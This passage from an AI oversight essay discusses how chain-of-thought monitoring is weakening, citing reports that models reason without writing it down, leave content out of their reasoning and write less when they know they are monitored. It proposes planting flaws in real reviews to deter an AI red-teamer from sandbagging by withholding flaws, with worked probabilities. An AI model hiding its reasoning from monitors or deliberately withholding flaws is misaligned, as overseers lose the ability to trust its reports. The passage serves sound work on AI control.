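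Reading the red-teamer's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out what it believes. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model it tested. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning once they know they are being monitored. A red-teamer might therefore recognise a planted flaw without writing that it had. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, say that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening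 faster than they expected.

It is probably best to plant flaws in real reviews instead of running separate tests, because the surroundings are then genuine and the red-teamer has to recognise the flaw itself as planted. That is harder if the flaw is an old mistake that somebody really made. Suspecting a test also gives the red-teamer a reason to report real flaws, since any of them might be planted. Suppose a quarter of the serious flaws it finds are planted and it can't tell which. If it withholds 10, the chance that none of them is planted is only about 6%. If it withholds just one, the chance is 75%, so planting deters habitual sandbagging much better than it deters a single well-chosen omission. For a plan where one omission could be disastrous, the overseer also needs a second reviewer that doesn't share the first one's reasons for withholding flaws.
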